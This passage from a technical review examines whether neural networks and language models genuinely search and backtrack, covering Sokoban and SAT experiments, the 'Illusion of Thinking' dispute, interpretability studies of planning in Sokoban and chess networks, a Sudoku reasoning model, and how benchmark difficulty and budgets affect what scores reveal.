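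The policy was also much better than the value estimate at avoiding dead ends. On positions from the test boards, the policy preferred the move in Sokolution's solution to every move into a dead end 81% of the time, compared with 38% for the value estimate. On the hard set, the figures were 68% and 37%. One dead end can make a search examine millions of extra positions, so avoiding it can matter more than estimating distances well.

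As with DPLL, bad guesses can slow this search but can't make it return a wrong solution. However, the policy reflects the boards it trained on and may help less on boards in a different style. The results hint at this dependence, since the search solved 93% of the training boards but at most half of the test boards. It is unclear why the search did better on the hard set, which was also new to the network.

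The results also make search effort harder to use as a measure of difficulty. On boards that both methods solved, the guided search explored far fewer positions, averaging 13,776 on the training boards it solved, compared with 191,436 for Sokolution. It took slightly longer because running the network is slow. A system that explores few positions on a board that is hard for another solver may have good guidance, or it may be planning inside the network, a possibility that the next section examines.

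### Lucky and unlucky runs

Feng and colleagues made each run different by randomly switching off parts of the network. They ran the search 200 times per board, with up to 300,000 expansions each time. On some boards, most runs finished quickly but a few took extremely long, producing a right heavy tail like those of the SAT solvers described earlier. On other boards, more than 90% of runs failed, but the few that succeeded were short. The researchers call this a left heavy tail because the rare runs are at the short end of the distribution. Most training boards had neither kind of tail. On the hard set, left heavy tails were more common and right heavy tails less common.

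They explain left heavy tails with a simple model. At most positions, the network's guidance is right or only slightly wrong, and the search recovers quickly. At a few critical positions, a wrong choice leads into a very large region with no solution. Suppose a board has seven critical positions and each run chooses correctly at each with probability 1/2. One run in 128 gets through all seven. If such a run takes 2,000 expansions, restarting every 2,000 expansions until a run succeeds takes 128 × 2,000 = 256,000 expansions on average. A single run of 300,000 expansions without restarts would fail 127 times out of 128.

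Feng and colleagues proved that if the number of critical positions grows only with the logarithm of the puzzle's size, a single run in this model almost always takes exponential time, but restarts reduce the expected time to polynomial. The reasoning resembles the earlier calculation for small backdoors. As evidence for the model, they report that large regions without a nearby solution were much rarer than small ones in the searches on 300 test boards. This fits a model with few critical positions, but testing whether their number grows logarithmically would require counting them on boards of increasing size.

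Restarts helped in practice once the budget was large enough. With a budget of about 2,000 expansions or more, two shorter runs solved more boards than one long run, and from about 5,000, five runs did better than two. If language models behave similarly, a test that allows one attempt per board will poorly measure their ability to solve hard boards. A model that solves a board once in 20 attempts will usually score zero on it, although a checker can immediately recognise the successful attempt.

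### Long solutions that need no search

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and N disks of different sizes, stacked on one peg with the largest at the bottom. The task is to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move the largest disk, one first has to move the other N − 1 to the spare peg, and afterwards one has to move them back on top. The minimum number of moves therefore satisfies

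M(N) = 2M(N − 1) + 1,

which gives M(N) = 2^N − 1. Eight disks take 255 moves, and twelve take 4,095.

No move requires trial and error, however. Every odd-numbered move takes the smallest disk to the next peg, always in the same direction. Every even-numbered move is the only legal one that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The puzzle mainly measures whether a system can follow a rule over many moves without a mistake. If a model makes each move correctly 99% of the time, it completes the 31 moves for five disks 73% of the time, the 255 moves for eight disks 8% of the time, and the 1,023 moves for ten disks about once in 29,000 attempts. Its accuracy collapses as disks are added, even though the larger puzzles still require no search.

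### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

This difference between length and search matters for *The Illusion of Thinking*, a much-discussed Apple study by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025). The study tested models on four puzzles, each at increasing sizes. The puzzles were the Tower of Hanoi; Checker Jumping, in which two rows of pieces swap places; Blocks World, in which blocks must be restacked; and River Crossing, in which actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

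The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek R1 with V3. They found three regimes:

- On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens.
- On medium puzzles, the reasoning models were ahead.
- On large puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero.

The reasoning models, which also included o3-mini, at first wrote more as the puzzles grew. Near the point where their accuracy collapsed, they began to write less, although they mostly had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

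*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) objected that the test's design caused much of the collapse. At about ten tokens per move, listing the 8,191 moves for 13 disks takes some 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 the models could use. Some River Crossing puzzles also had no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that N pairs can cross in a boat for k people only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. A boat for three can therefore take at most five pairs across, but the original study used it for six or more. Models scored zero on these puzzles whatever they answered. A short program would have caught the error, because six pairs and a boat have only 2¹³ = 8,192 possible arrangements on two banks.

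Shojaee and colleagues later removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks and those with six or more pairs. They argued that their main finding still held because the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, far below the token limit. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reran the Tower of Hanoi with a limit of 30,000 tokens, found no cut-off answers and also concluded that the limit was not the main cause of the failures.

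In a corrected version of the reply, Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models stop early by choice. One model had written that it would stop there to keep the answer from getting too long. Stopping early can explain incomplete lists of moves, but not lists with an illegal move near the beginning.

Lawsen also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. In a small number of trials, they nearly always succeeded. The program is a textbook exercise, so this shows that the models knew the method. Neither this success nor their failure to write out every move shows whether they could have found the method by search.

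In another Apple experiment, Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping into the prompt, and the models failed at about the same sizes as before. This would be expected if the models already knew the method and had trouble carrying it out, though the researchers found it surprising because finding a solution should take more work than carrying it out. *LEAD* (2026) uses the same two puzzles explicitly to test execution, with the best strategy in the prompt. A constant error rate per move can't be the whole explanation, though, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve.

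The smaller River Crossing puzzles are better evidence about search. With three pairs and a boat for two, the solution has only 11 crossings, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually went wrong after about four. Length can't explain this failure, and a systematic search would consider at most 128 arrangements. The model may still have made a bookkeeping mistake by misapplying the rule about who can be together. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing puzzles with many pairs are rare on the web, so models may not have seen many in training. However, the three-pair version is a reworded version of the old jealous husbands puzzle.

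The Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is NP-hard to find in general, but the checker accepted any valid one. A model can easily find a valid solution by putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks. As Lawsen notes, a model that followed the instructions would have attempted a harder task than the one the researchers scored.

Later models have done better on the Tower of Hanoi. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5-mini solved 73% of a range of Hanoi puzzles on its own. The success rate was 91% when a set of language-model agents turned the puzzle into a formal description and passed it to a planning program.

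### A Sokoban corridor

The same confusion can arise with Sokoban, even though the general problem is PSPACE-hard. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini et al., 2026) tested models on corridors one square wide, with the player at one end, the target at the other and a single box in between. In a corridor of five squares with the box in the middle, the solution is "right, right, right". The 80 boards had corridors 5 to 100 squares long, running in four directions. An answer counted as correct only if it had exactly the right number of moves.

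DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120B all did well on short corridors, got rapidly worse on medium ones and failed almost completely on long ones. Monti and colleagues found that the models struggled with solutions of more than 25 to 30 moves and took this as a sign of a basic limit on planning ahead. But a corridor offers no choice between pushes and no dead end to avoid, and the researchers think most mistakes came from miscounting the squares. As with the Tower of Hanoi, a small chance of error at each step is enough to make accuracy collapse on long corridors.

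GPT-5-mini's accuracy improved only modestly when it had access to a planning program that solves any correctly described board. The model's description contained a syntax error in only seven of 320 attempts, so in most failures the planner solved a board of the wrong length. Vertical corridors were harder than horizontal ones, which again suggests that the model has trouble reading the board, since rotating the board doesn't change the plan.

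La Malfa and colleagues tested more models on the hardest corridors, those 90 to 100 squares long. The figure for GPT-5-mini alone is an average of Monti and colleagues' results.

| Model | Alone | With agents and a planner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | about 13% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 34% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76% | 68% |

Two of the four models did worse with the planner than without it. If search were the difficulty, having a program do the search should have helped them.

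SokoBench also shows that the length of a model's reasoning can be misleading as evidence of search. On the corridors they solved, GPT-5-mini wrote about 30 more tokens for each additional square and R1 about 51 more, although there was nothing to search. In failed attempts on long corridors, models often repeated the same move or thought until they ran out of tokens, without exploring anything new.

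### Language models on real Sokoban boards

In 2024, nearly all language models could not solve Sokoban boards with real choices. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 55 generated boards with one to four boxes, on grids from 4 by 4 to 10 by 10. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved seven (12.7%), its smaller relative o1-mini solved six, and Llama 3.1 405B solved none. By contrast, o1-preview solved 97.8% of small Blocksworld problems. Its Sokoban success rate rose to 43.6% when a program checked its plans and reported the errors back to it over several rounds. Part of the trial and error then happened outside the model, because the checker was rejecting bad plans.

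In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 45 new, much harder boards with up to 78 boxes. They described the boards in a formal planning language and gave each model one attempt per board, without tools. In a second version, they replaced all the names with random strings, so that nothing mentioned boxes or pushing. They also gave three planning programs 30 minutes per board, and two of those programs appear below.

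| System | Solved, original names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 22 | 22 |
| LAMA (planner) | 21 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 15 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14 | 11 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 |

The random names hurt GPT-5 and R1 badly, so these models had relied on the familiar words. The random names barely affected Gemini 3.1 Pro, but in its written reasoning it regularly recognised the game as Sokoban from the structure of the rules. Random names therefore don't reliably prevent a model from using what it knows about Sokoban. Still, any plan that passed the checker was valid, and knowing the game doesn't give a model the solution to a newly generated board.

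Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 tasks across the study's eight kinds of problem, while the best planner solved 234. Corrêa and colleagues observe that language models did especially well where the same pattern of actions repeats. In one such problem, which involves collecting spanners and tightening nuts, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 each solved all 45 tasks, and the best planner solved 38.

The Sokoban scores mix the difficulty of finding a plan with that of writing it out correctly, because the boards varied greatly in size and the planners' solutions ran to as many as 860 steps. The models may therefore have fallen behind because of the length of the plans as well as the search required. Gemini 3.1 Pro also trailed the planners, by 36 tasks to 45, on an elevator problem that requires no search. A system can always solve that problem by delivering one passenger at a time, but with up to 470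 passengers, it has to write a very long plan.

Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, has more recent Sokoban scores but gives few details about the boards. Its *Task Performance on Sokoban* and *Sokoban on Sokoban* listings date from May 2026, and its *Sokoban on Sokoban (Standard)* listing dates from November 2025. The table compares some of their figures with the results above.

| Source of the result | Model | Boards solved |
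|---|---|---|
| Valmeekam and colleagues, 1 to 4 boxes | o1-preview | 12.7% |
| Corrêa and colleagues, up to 78 boxes | GPT-5 | 33% |
| Corrêa and colleagues, up to 78 boxes | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33% |
| Wizwand, "Standard" | o3 | 98.8% |
| Wizwand, "Standard" | GPT-5 | 96.9% |
| Wizwand, "Task Performance" | Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.2% |
| Wizwand, "Task Performance" | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.1% |
| Wizwand, "Sokoban on Sokoban" | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% |
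| Wizwand, "Sokoban on Sokoban" | GPT-5.5 | 35% |

GPT-5 solved almost every board in one Sokoban collection and a third of those in another. Readers can infer almost nothing about search from a Sokoban solve rate unless it comes with the number of boxes, the length of the solutions and some measure of how many positions a solver has to explore. There seem to be no published Sokoban results yet for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

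## Can search be seen in a model's written reasoning or inside its network?

Scores and response lengths are only indirect evidence of search. Researchers have also looked for it in the steps models write before answering and in their activations (the numbers a network computes while producing its output). Where to look depends on how much a model can work out without writing anything.

### What a model can compute in one pass

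Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that pass the text so far through a series of layers to produce the next token. Each layer processes every position in the text at once, so a computation can use another's result only in a later layer. The number of layers is fixed, however many clauses a formula has.

Hazra and colleagues summarise what theorists have proved about this limit. In 2023 Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer without written steps can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of a fixed depth can handle. A year later, Peng and colleagues showed that such a model can't solve 2-SAT or Horn-SAT in general if two complexity classes are different, as most theorists believe. Both problems can involve arbitrarily long chains of forced values.

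These results concern formulas of growing size. A network with enough layers can still solve short ones, as the hand-built BERT did for puzzles of up to ten steps. It also doesn't always need one layer per step. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, a 2024 study of transformers trained to find paths in graphs, worked out the method its models had learned. For each node, the model stores a set of nodes that can be reached from it, and each layer merges these sets. Suppose arrows lead from a to b, b to c, and so on up to i. If each set extends two arrows ahead, a's set includes c, and c's set includes e. Merging them extends a's set to e, four arrows ahead, and the next layer extends it to i, eight arrows ahead. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) uses the same doubling in a proof, splitting any path of more than r and at most 2r edges into its first r edges and the rest.

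This method never tries a choice and undoes it, so it isn't search in the sense used here, despite the papers' titles. It is a sound way to find paths, including the chains of implications in 2-SAT, but the number of layers limits how long a path it can follow. The models learned it only when the training graphs were suitably distributed, and models of every size struggled on larger graphs, even when they could write intermediate steps.

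Written steps remove the limit in principle, because each new token starts another pass that can read everything written so far. A transformer can solve any problem in P if the number of steps it can write is polynomial in the input length, but this may not be enough for 3-SAT, which is not known to be in P.

### A transformer built to backtrack

In *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) proved that a transformer can decide 3-SAT by writing out a backtracking search. Their network has seven layers and handles all formulas up to a chosen number of variables and clauses.

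In each pass, the network checks every clause against the values set so far for contradictions and forced values, as DPLL does. It can check all clauses at once, so it only needs to write tokens for guesses, forced values, backtracks and the final answer.

The proof allows up to p × 2^(p+1) written steps for p variables, or about 42 million for 20 variables. Pan and colleagues also built the network and ran it on random formulas near the threshold with 4 to 20 variables. It made no mistakes, and at 20 variables its written reasoning stayed within about 485 tokens because forced values had eliminated most of the branches.

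The researchers then tested whether ordinary training could produce a similar procedure. They trained small language models on 500,000 formulas with written-out searches, where the formulas had either 6 to 10 variables or 11 to 15. The models' verdicts were right more than 99% of the time on new formulas in the same size range, even on pairs that differed by one literal and on formulas sampled differently from the training data. The BERT models described earlier, which answered in a single pass, had failed when the sampling changed.

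However, accuracy fell sharply on formulas with more variables than those in training. Unfamiliar variable names can't explain the drop, because the researchers had shuffled the names so that training covered all 20. The models had learned a procedure that worked for the formula sizes in training but didn't carry over to longer formulas. Pan and colleagues' hand-built network also has a maximum size and needs more parameters to handle more variables.

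A program could check whether every step in these models' written searches was valid. In one comparison, models trained on formulas with unevenly distributed variables and signs gave the right verdict on 99.8% of the one-literal pairs with 11 to 15 variables, but only 86.1% of their searches were valid throughout. On about one formula in seven, therefore, they reached the right answer after at least one wrong step, even though they were trained only on valid searches.

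### Reading R1's working-out

DeepSeek R1 was not designed specifically to solve SAT formulas, so its written reasoning is harder to check. Hazra and colleagues annotated examples of this reasoning by hand and compared them with known search methods. They found that R1 built search trees, followed forced values, looked ahead before choosing, and went back after contradictions. It sometimes jumped back over several choices at once, as CDCL solvers do.

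In one example, R1 wrongly called a satisfiable formula with ten variables unsatisfiable. R1 first looked for clauses with a single literal, although every clause had three. It then looked for variables that appeared with only one sign and counted how often each variable occurred. After assigning values to some variables, it found that variable 1 would have to be both true and false. It traced the conflict to setting variable 6 to true, then went back and set it to false.

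But R1 also made bookkeeping mistakes. It had set variable 3 to true because variable 6 was true, and it kept using this value after undoing the choice. Later, it decided that "not 10, or 5, or 4" required variable 5 to be true, even though the clause was already satisfied because variable 10 was false. It finally suggested that the formula had no solution because every path it had tried had failed, but it had left part of the tree unexplored.

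GPT-4o failed on the same formula in a simpler way. It went through the clauses in order and set variables to satisfy each one. When it reached "not 10, or 5, or 4", variable 10 was true and variables 5 and 4 were false, so the clause failed. GPT-4o declared the formula unsatisfiable without changing any of its earlier choices.

R1's search was less systematic when the formula appeared as a restaurant menu. It still backtracked and corrected itself, but it had trouble turning the guests' preferences into clauses, and it mixed tree search with local changes to the food order. In the published example, it classified an unsatisfiable menu as satisfiable. Hazra and colleagues concluded that R1's reasoning still depended on familiar formats.

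*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) notes that reading examples by hand is subjective and can miss subtle patterns, and develops an automatic way to sort reasoning steps into types. Either method can show that a passage looks like backtracking, but this doesn't establish that the passage functions as backtracking in producing the answer.

### Does the text report the computation?

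In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue that people should stop treating the text a model writes before its answer as a record of its reasoning. R1-style training typically rewards correct final answers, whether or not the steps before them are valid. A model may write "aha" or "wait" because people write such words while solving problems, not because anything has changed inside it.

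Their main evidence comes from small transformers trained to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of a search by A* (a standard path-finding algorithm), and the resulting path. The group checked every step of the models' searches and found only a loose connection between valid searches and correct paths. They then trained models on swapped records, where each search came from a different maze. These models found paths about as well as before, or better. Accuracy dropped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped records. Further training that rewarded correct paths made the models more accurate, but the models trained on swapped records still produced almost entirely invalid searches.

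The swapped records contained no useful information about the maze being solved, so these models must have found the paths some other way. This is strong evidence that search-like text doesn't prove search, but it also means the mazes were easy enough to solve without a meaningful written search. To solve a problem that needs more dependent steps than one pass can carry out, a model has to store intermediate results in its text. It could store them in a form that has little to do with what the words mean, but the theory still implies that the model needs the text to solve such problems.

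People who read the text as reasoning point to passages that resemble reflection or insight, and to correlations between certain kinds of passage and correct answers. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that these analyses are mostly qualitative and don't show that the passages lead to the correct answers. They accept that some of the text may be readable as reasoning, but consider this accidental and unreliable.

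Hazra and colleagues' annotations are somewhat better evidence of search than the word "aha", because they record which values R1 had set and whether each step followed. One of R1's mistakes suggests that it was using what it had written. After backtracking, it still treated variable 3 as true and derived a value for variable 2 from it, as one would expect if it had reread an outdated line. A stronger test would be to change a value halfway through the text, let the model continue, and see whether its later steps and final answer change to match.

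Researchers can look for search in written reasoning only when they can see a model's full reasoning. R1's is available, but Kambhampati and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not release the raw reasoning of their main commercial models. Summaries of hidden reasoning can't establish whether a model searched, because a model or another program writes them afterwards.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

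A network can plan without writing out its reasoning. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network to play Sokoban by rewarding it for progress, without giving it a planning algorithm or a model of the game's rules. The network keeps a set of activations for each square of the board and updates them several times before each move. It solved 99% of new boards with four boxes.

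Guez and colleagues judged planning by the network's behaviour. In one test, the network solved more boards when it had extra time to compute before its first move. They also made harder test sets by removing boards that trained networks could already solve. A rule of thumb good enough for the ordinary boards would fail on many of the remaining ones.

Later studies looked inside networks of this design. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a particular fact from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted whether the player would later push a box off it, and in which direction. The probes were far more accurate when given the network's activations than when given the board, so the network had already computed much of the plan. The predicted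 pushes joined up to form paths from boxes to targets.

As the network computed, the paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In one example, the network dropped a blocked route and formed a longer one. Bush and colleagues then altered the activations that encoded the plan and could steer the network to follow a different plan. This step was needed because probes can detect information that a network never uses.

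Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a similar test on hard boards. Their probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. When they changed the planned direction of a box, the network followed the new direction 49% of the time. The figure was 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without obviously trapping the box. Changing the player's predicted path worked only 7% of the time, even though a probe could read that path fairly well. The network's decisions seem to depend mainly on its plan for the boxes.

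More computation made the plans longer and more accurate. On boards that the network solved only with six extra steps of computation, it pushed its first box onto a target about four moves too early without those steps. The network also sometimes moved the player in a circle without touching a box, although every move carried a small penalty. Giving it the six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles, so it had probably been circling to gain time to compute.

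Whether this counts as search depends on the definition. Taufeeque and colleagues require a search to generate several plans, predict their outcomes and choose the best. They found no sign that the network scored competing plans. The computing time it needed also did not track the number of positions A* explored. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in this sense. The definition used here is broader, because it requires undoing failed choices but not scoring competing plans.

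Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a mechanism that they call a form of backtracking. Some of the network's connections extend a planned path square by square. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so that another path can replace it. This differs from DPLL, which goes through the alternatives systematically and can determine that none works.

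### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess makes it harder to tell planning from learned patterns, because a strong player can often recognise a good move at once. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network that suggests moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The full engine uses a separate search program to explore many lines of play, but the researchers switched this off, so the network had to choose a move in a single pass through 15 layers.

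They started with 900,000 puzzles, each with one winning first move, and discarded every puzzle that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve. They also discarded those Leela itself got wrong, because its activations might not represent the correct line of play. This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%. If the weaker network had learned the obvious patterns, those patterns could not explain Leela's success on the remaining puzzles.

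However, Leela may have learned subtler patterns than the smaller network, so the filter doesn't prove that it looks ahead. The researchers therefore intervened in its activations. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that altered Leela's top move but had little effect on the smaller network's. They then copied activations from the altered board into Leela's forward pass on the original board, one square and one layer at a time.

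The square where the solution's third move (the player's second) would land was unusually important. Replacing the activations at that square in one of the middle layers lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For the most influential unrelated square, the average drop was 0.55, which would reduce 50% to about 37%.

The researchers also found a connection that carries information from this future square back to the first move's square. Setting a single number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in an untrained copy of the network.

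These figures apply only to hard puzzles that Leela solves. The filter also favoured sacrifices, in which the player gives up a piece for a later gain. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece. The results were weaker when the two squares differed.

Jenner and colleagues looked at only one line of play per puzzle, so they could not tell whether Leela compares alternatives. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) reports evidence that Leela considers more than one line and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

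A network can look ahead correctly and still not play the move it has found. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off Leela's top move after each layer. They collected 8,648 hard puzzles in which the winning move was the top move after an earlier layer but not in the final output. The same tests as before showed that look-ahead was still working on these puzzles, but the last layers had shifted towards safer play, typically replacing a sacrifice with a quiet move.

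The researchers then adjusted the network's activations to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on its choice of move, and it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the same method raised the success rate from 88.6% to 92.4% but also caused some new mistakes. A wrong answer from such a network therefore doesn't prove that it failed to look ahead.

### Is a recursive Sudoku solver guessing?

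*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) examines the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small network that repeatedly updates an internal state before answering. After training on variants of 1,000 extremely hard Sudoku puzzles, HRM solved 55% of new ones. DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none.

On a single puzzle, HRM's error usually stayed at about the same level for many updates and then suddenly dropped to zero, or never did. Averaged over many puzzles, the error fell smoothly with each update, which made it look as if HRM were gradually improving its answer. On individual puzzles, its internal state had often settled on a wrong grid. In an example that Ren and Liu mapped in detail, the wrong grid broke few of the Sudoku rules, and moving towards the correct grid would at first have broken more.

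They concluded that HRM was guessing and gave it more guesses. In one method, they swapped digits, for example writing every 3 as a 7 and every 7 as a 3, then translated the answer back. In another, they used ten versions of the network saved at different points in training. In both cases, they took the most common answer among the finished attempts.

| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Original HRM | 55.0% |
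| Easier puzzles added to training | 59.9% |
| Ten saved versions | 64.2% |
| Swapped digits | 73.2% |
| Swapped digits and ten saved versions | 85.4% |
| All three changes | 96.9% |

HRM's sudden successes and its benefit from extra attempts don't rule out search. Backtracking solvers can also succeed abruptly and benefit from restarts. HRM's wrong grids resemble the dead ends of a local search program such as WalkSAT, where every small change makes things worse. Ren and Liu themselves say it would be premature to conclude that HRM minimises the number of broken rules.

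HRM's failures on very easy puzzles are more revealing, because a solver that worked from the rules would fill a single blank at once. When only one row or one cell was blank, HRM kept a stable, correct answer only about 75% of the time. Sometimes it found the answer and then changed it, and it could overwrite digits that were given in the puzzle. Ren and Liu trace the problem to the training data, which contained only extremely hard puzzles. Adding partly solved copies of those puzzles eliminated the problem.

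Kambhampati and colleagues describe a similar failure in their maze experiments. A transformer trained on complicated mazes could not cross a space with no walls, and often wrote an extremely long search before failing. Neither network had learned a procedure that finishes sooner when there is less to do, and testing only on hard instances would not have revealed this.

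## Which abilities appear only on hard problems, and how can they be detected?

Easy instances rarely require a system to notice and undo a wrong choice. If a few forced values or one good guess lead straight to the answer, as in many of SATLIB's 20-variable formulas, a system that can't backtrack does as well as one that can. Only harder instances can reveal the difference, and many tests contain few of them.

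### How easy instances hide a difference

Suppose two systems both get 95% of easy instances right, but on hard ones, the first gets 10% and the second 80%. If 5% of the test is hard, their totals are

0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 10% = 90.75%

0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 80% = 94.25%.

If only ten of a test's 200 instances are hard, a 70-point gap between two systems on those ten shrinks to 3.5 points in the overall score. Two equally good systems would differ by that much about one time in five. On the ten hard instances alone, one system would score about 1 out of 10 and the other about 8.

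Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, treat a benchmark score as an average over the mix of difficulties in the benchmark. They estimated the difficulty of every item in 25 popular benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 1. Eight of the benchmarks had a gap, with no items in it, that covered at least a tenth of the scale. In AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the five largest gaps together cover half the scale. If a model improves only within such a gap, its score may not change, and Sun and colleagues prove that repeating the test doesn't help.

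However, they rescaled the difficulties separately for each benchmark, so a benchmark can cover its own scale evenly and still be too easy for current models.

If every instance is too hard, all the models fail and their scores don't show which is better. Every model scored zero on the largest puzzles in "The Illusion of Thinking", so a test using only those puzzles would have hidden the reasoning models' lead on medium ones.

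A builder can avoid both problems with a hardness ladder, a series of batches that are each harder than the last. Each system attempts every batch, which gives a curve of accuracy against hardness instead of an average. The informative band for two systems excludes hardness levels where both score near the ceiling or both score near the floor. The floor is close to zero for checked solutions and 50% for SAT or UNSAT verdicts on a balanced test.

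The range of difficulty that separates systems depends on the systems being compared. In Lin and colleagues' house puzzles, o1 and DeepSeek R1 were about one point apart on the smallest grids and 14 points apart on the largest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were nine points apart on the second-smallest group of grids but only half a point apart on the largest, because both scored almost zero there. A test therefore needs some problems easy enough for the weakest system to solve and some hard enough for the strongest to fail.

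### Estimating difficulty from the answers

A ladder needs a measure of hardness, and solver effort may be the wrong one for language models. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests, estimates difficulty from the test-takers' own answers. Its simplest version gives each system an ability θ and each item a difficulty b, and assumes that

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ)).

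A program then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the observed answers. When a system's ability θ equals a problem's difficulty b, the probability of a correct answer is one half. The table shows the formula's predictions for two systems with abilities 1 and 3.

| Item difficulty | Ability 1 | Ability 3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 98.2% | 99.8% | 1.6 points |
| 0 | 73.1% | 95.3% | 22.2 points |
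| 2 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 46.2 points |
| 4 | 4.7% | 26.9% | 22.2 points |
| 7 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 1.6 points |

The gap is largest on items whose difficulty is halfway between the two abilities, and it almost disappears on very easy and very hard items. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses the same property to evaluate single models, because an item is most informative when its difficulty is close to the model's ability. Under the formula above, an item that a model solves half the time gives about 14 times as much information about the model's ability as one it solves 98.2% of the time.

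Sun and colleagues argue that an item's failure rate is a poor measure of difficulty because it matters which models failed. But if every model attempts every item equally often, this simple version ranks the items in the same order as their failure rates. It adds a scale on which distances are meaningful, and it can compare items that different models attempted.

For logic problems, the main benefit of estimating difficulty from models' answers is that the estimate doesn't depend on a solver. Verma found that a solver's conflict counts did not predict which formulas three language models got wrong. An evaluation builder could first estimate difficulty from the models' answers, then check which properties of the formulas predict it, such as length, number of solutions or backdoor size.

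The same experiment also shows where the method can fail. Llama 3.3 did better on ladder formulas than on expander formulas, while Llama 4 did much worse on the ladder formulas. No single difficulty value per formula can fit both results. The poor fit is still useful, because it suggests that the two models respond to different features of the formulas.

The estimates also don't show why an item is hard. If most of the models call every formula satisfiable, all UNSAT formulas will look hard, however little search they need. Using checked assignments, or counting a matched pair as one item, would reduce this problem.

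Estimates based on few models may also be imprecise. Sun and colleagues mostly used 12 models, with up to 32 attempts per item, and found that their estimates were stable when they left out one model at a time. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that even hundreds of models can give much less precise estimates than the large groups of people who take human tests. It gets more information from each answer by using the probability a model gives to the correct option. This method requires the model to answer immediately, so it doesn't suit tests of search that the model writes out.

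### What accuracy against budget can reveal

A budget curve gives the system more tokens, attempts or search steps on the same instances, whereas a hardness ladder changes the instances and keeps the budget fixed. Feng and colleagues' Sokoban results at 1,000 and 32,000 expansions are two points on a budget curve.

The table gives the curves one would expect from three kinds of system when a program checks every proposed solution.

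| System | One longer attempt | More separate attempts | Instances that need more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shortcut | No change | No change | No change unless the cue changes too |
| Blind guessing | Rises if the system keeps guessing | Rises at the rate chance predicts | Depends only on the share of solutions |
| Search | Rises once there is room to finish | Rises slowly or not at all if each attempt is too short | Needs a larger budget for the same accuracy |

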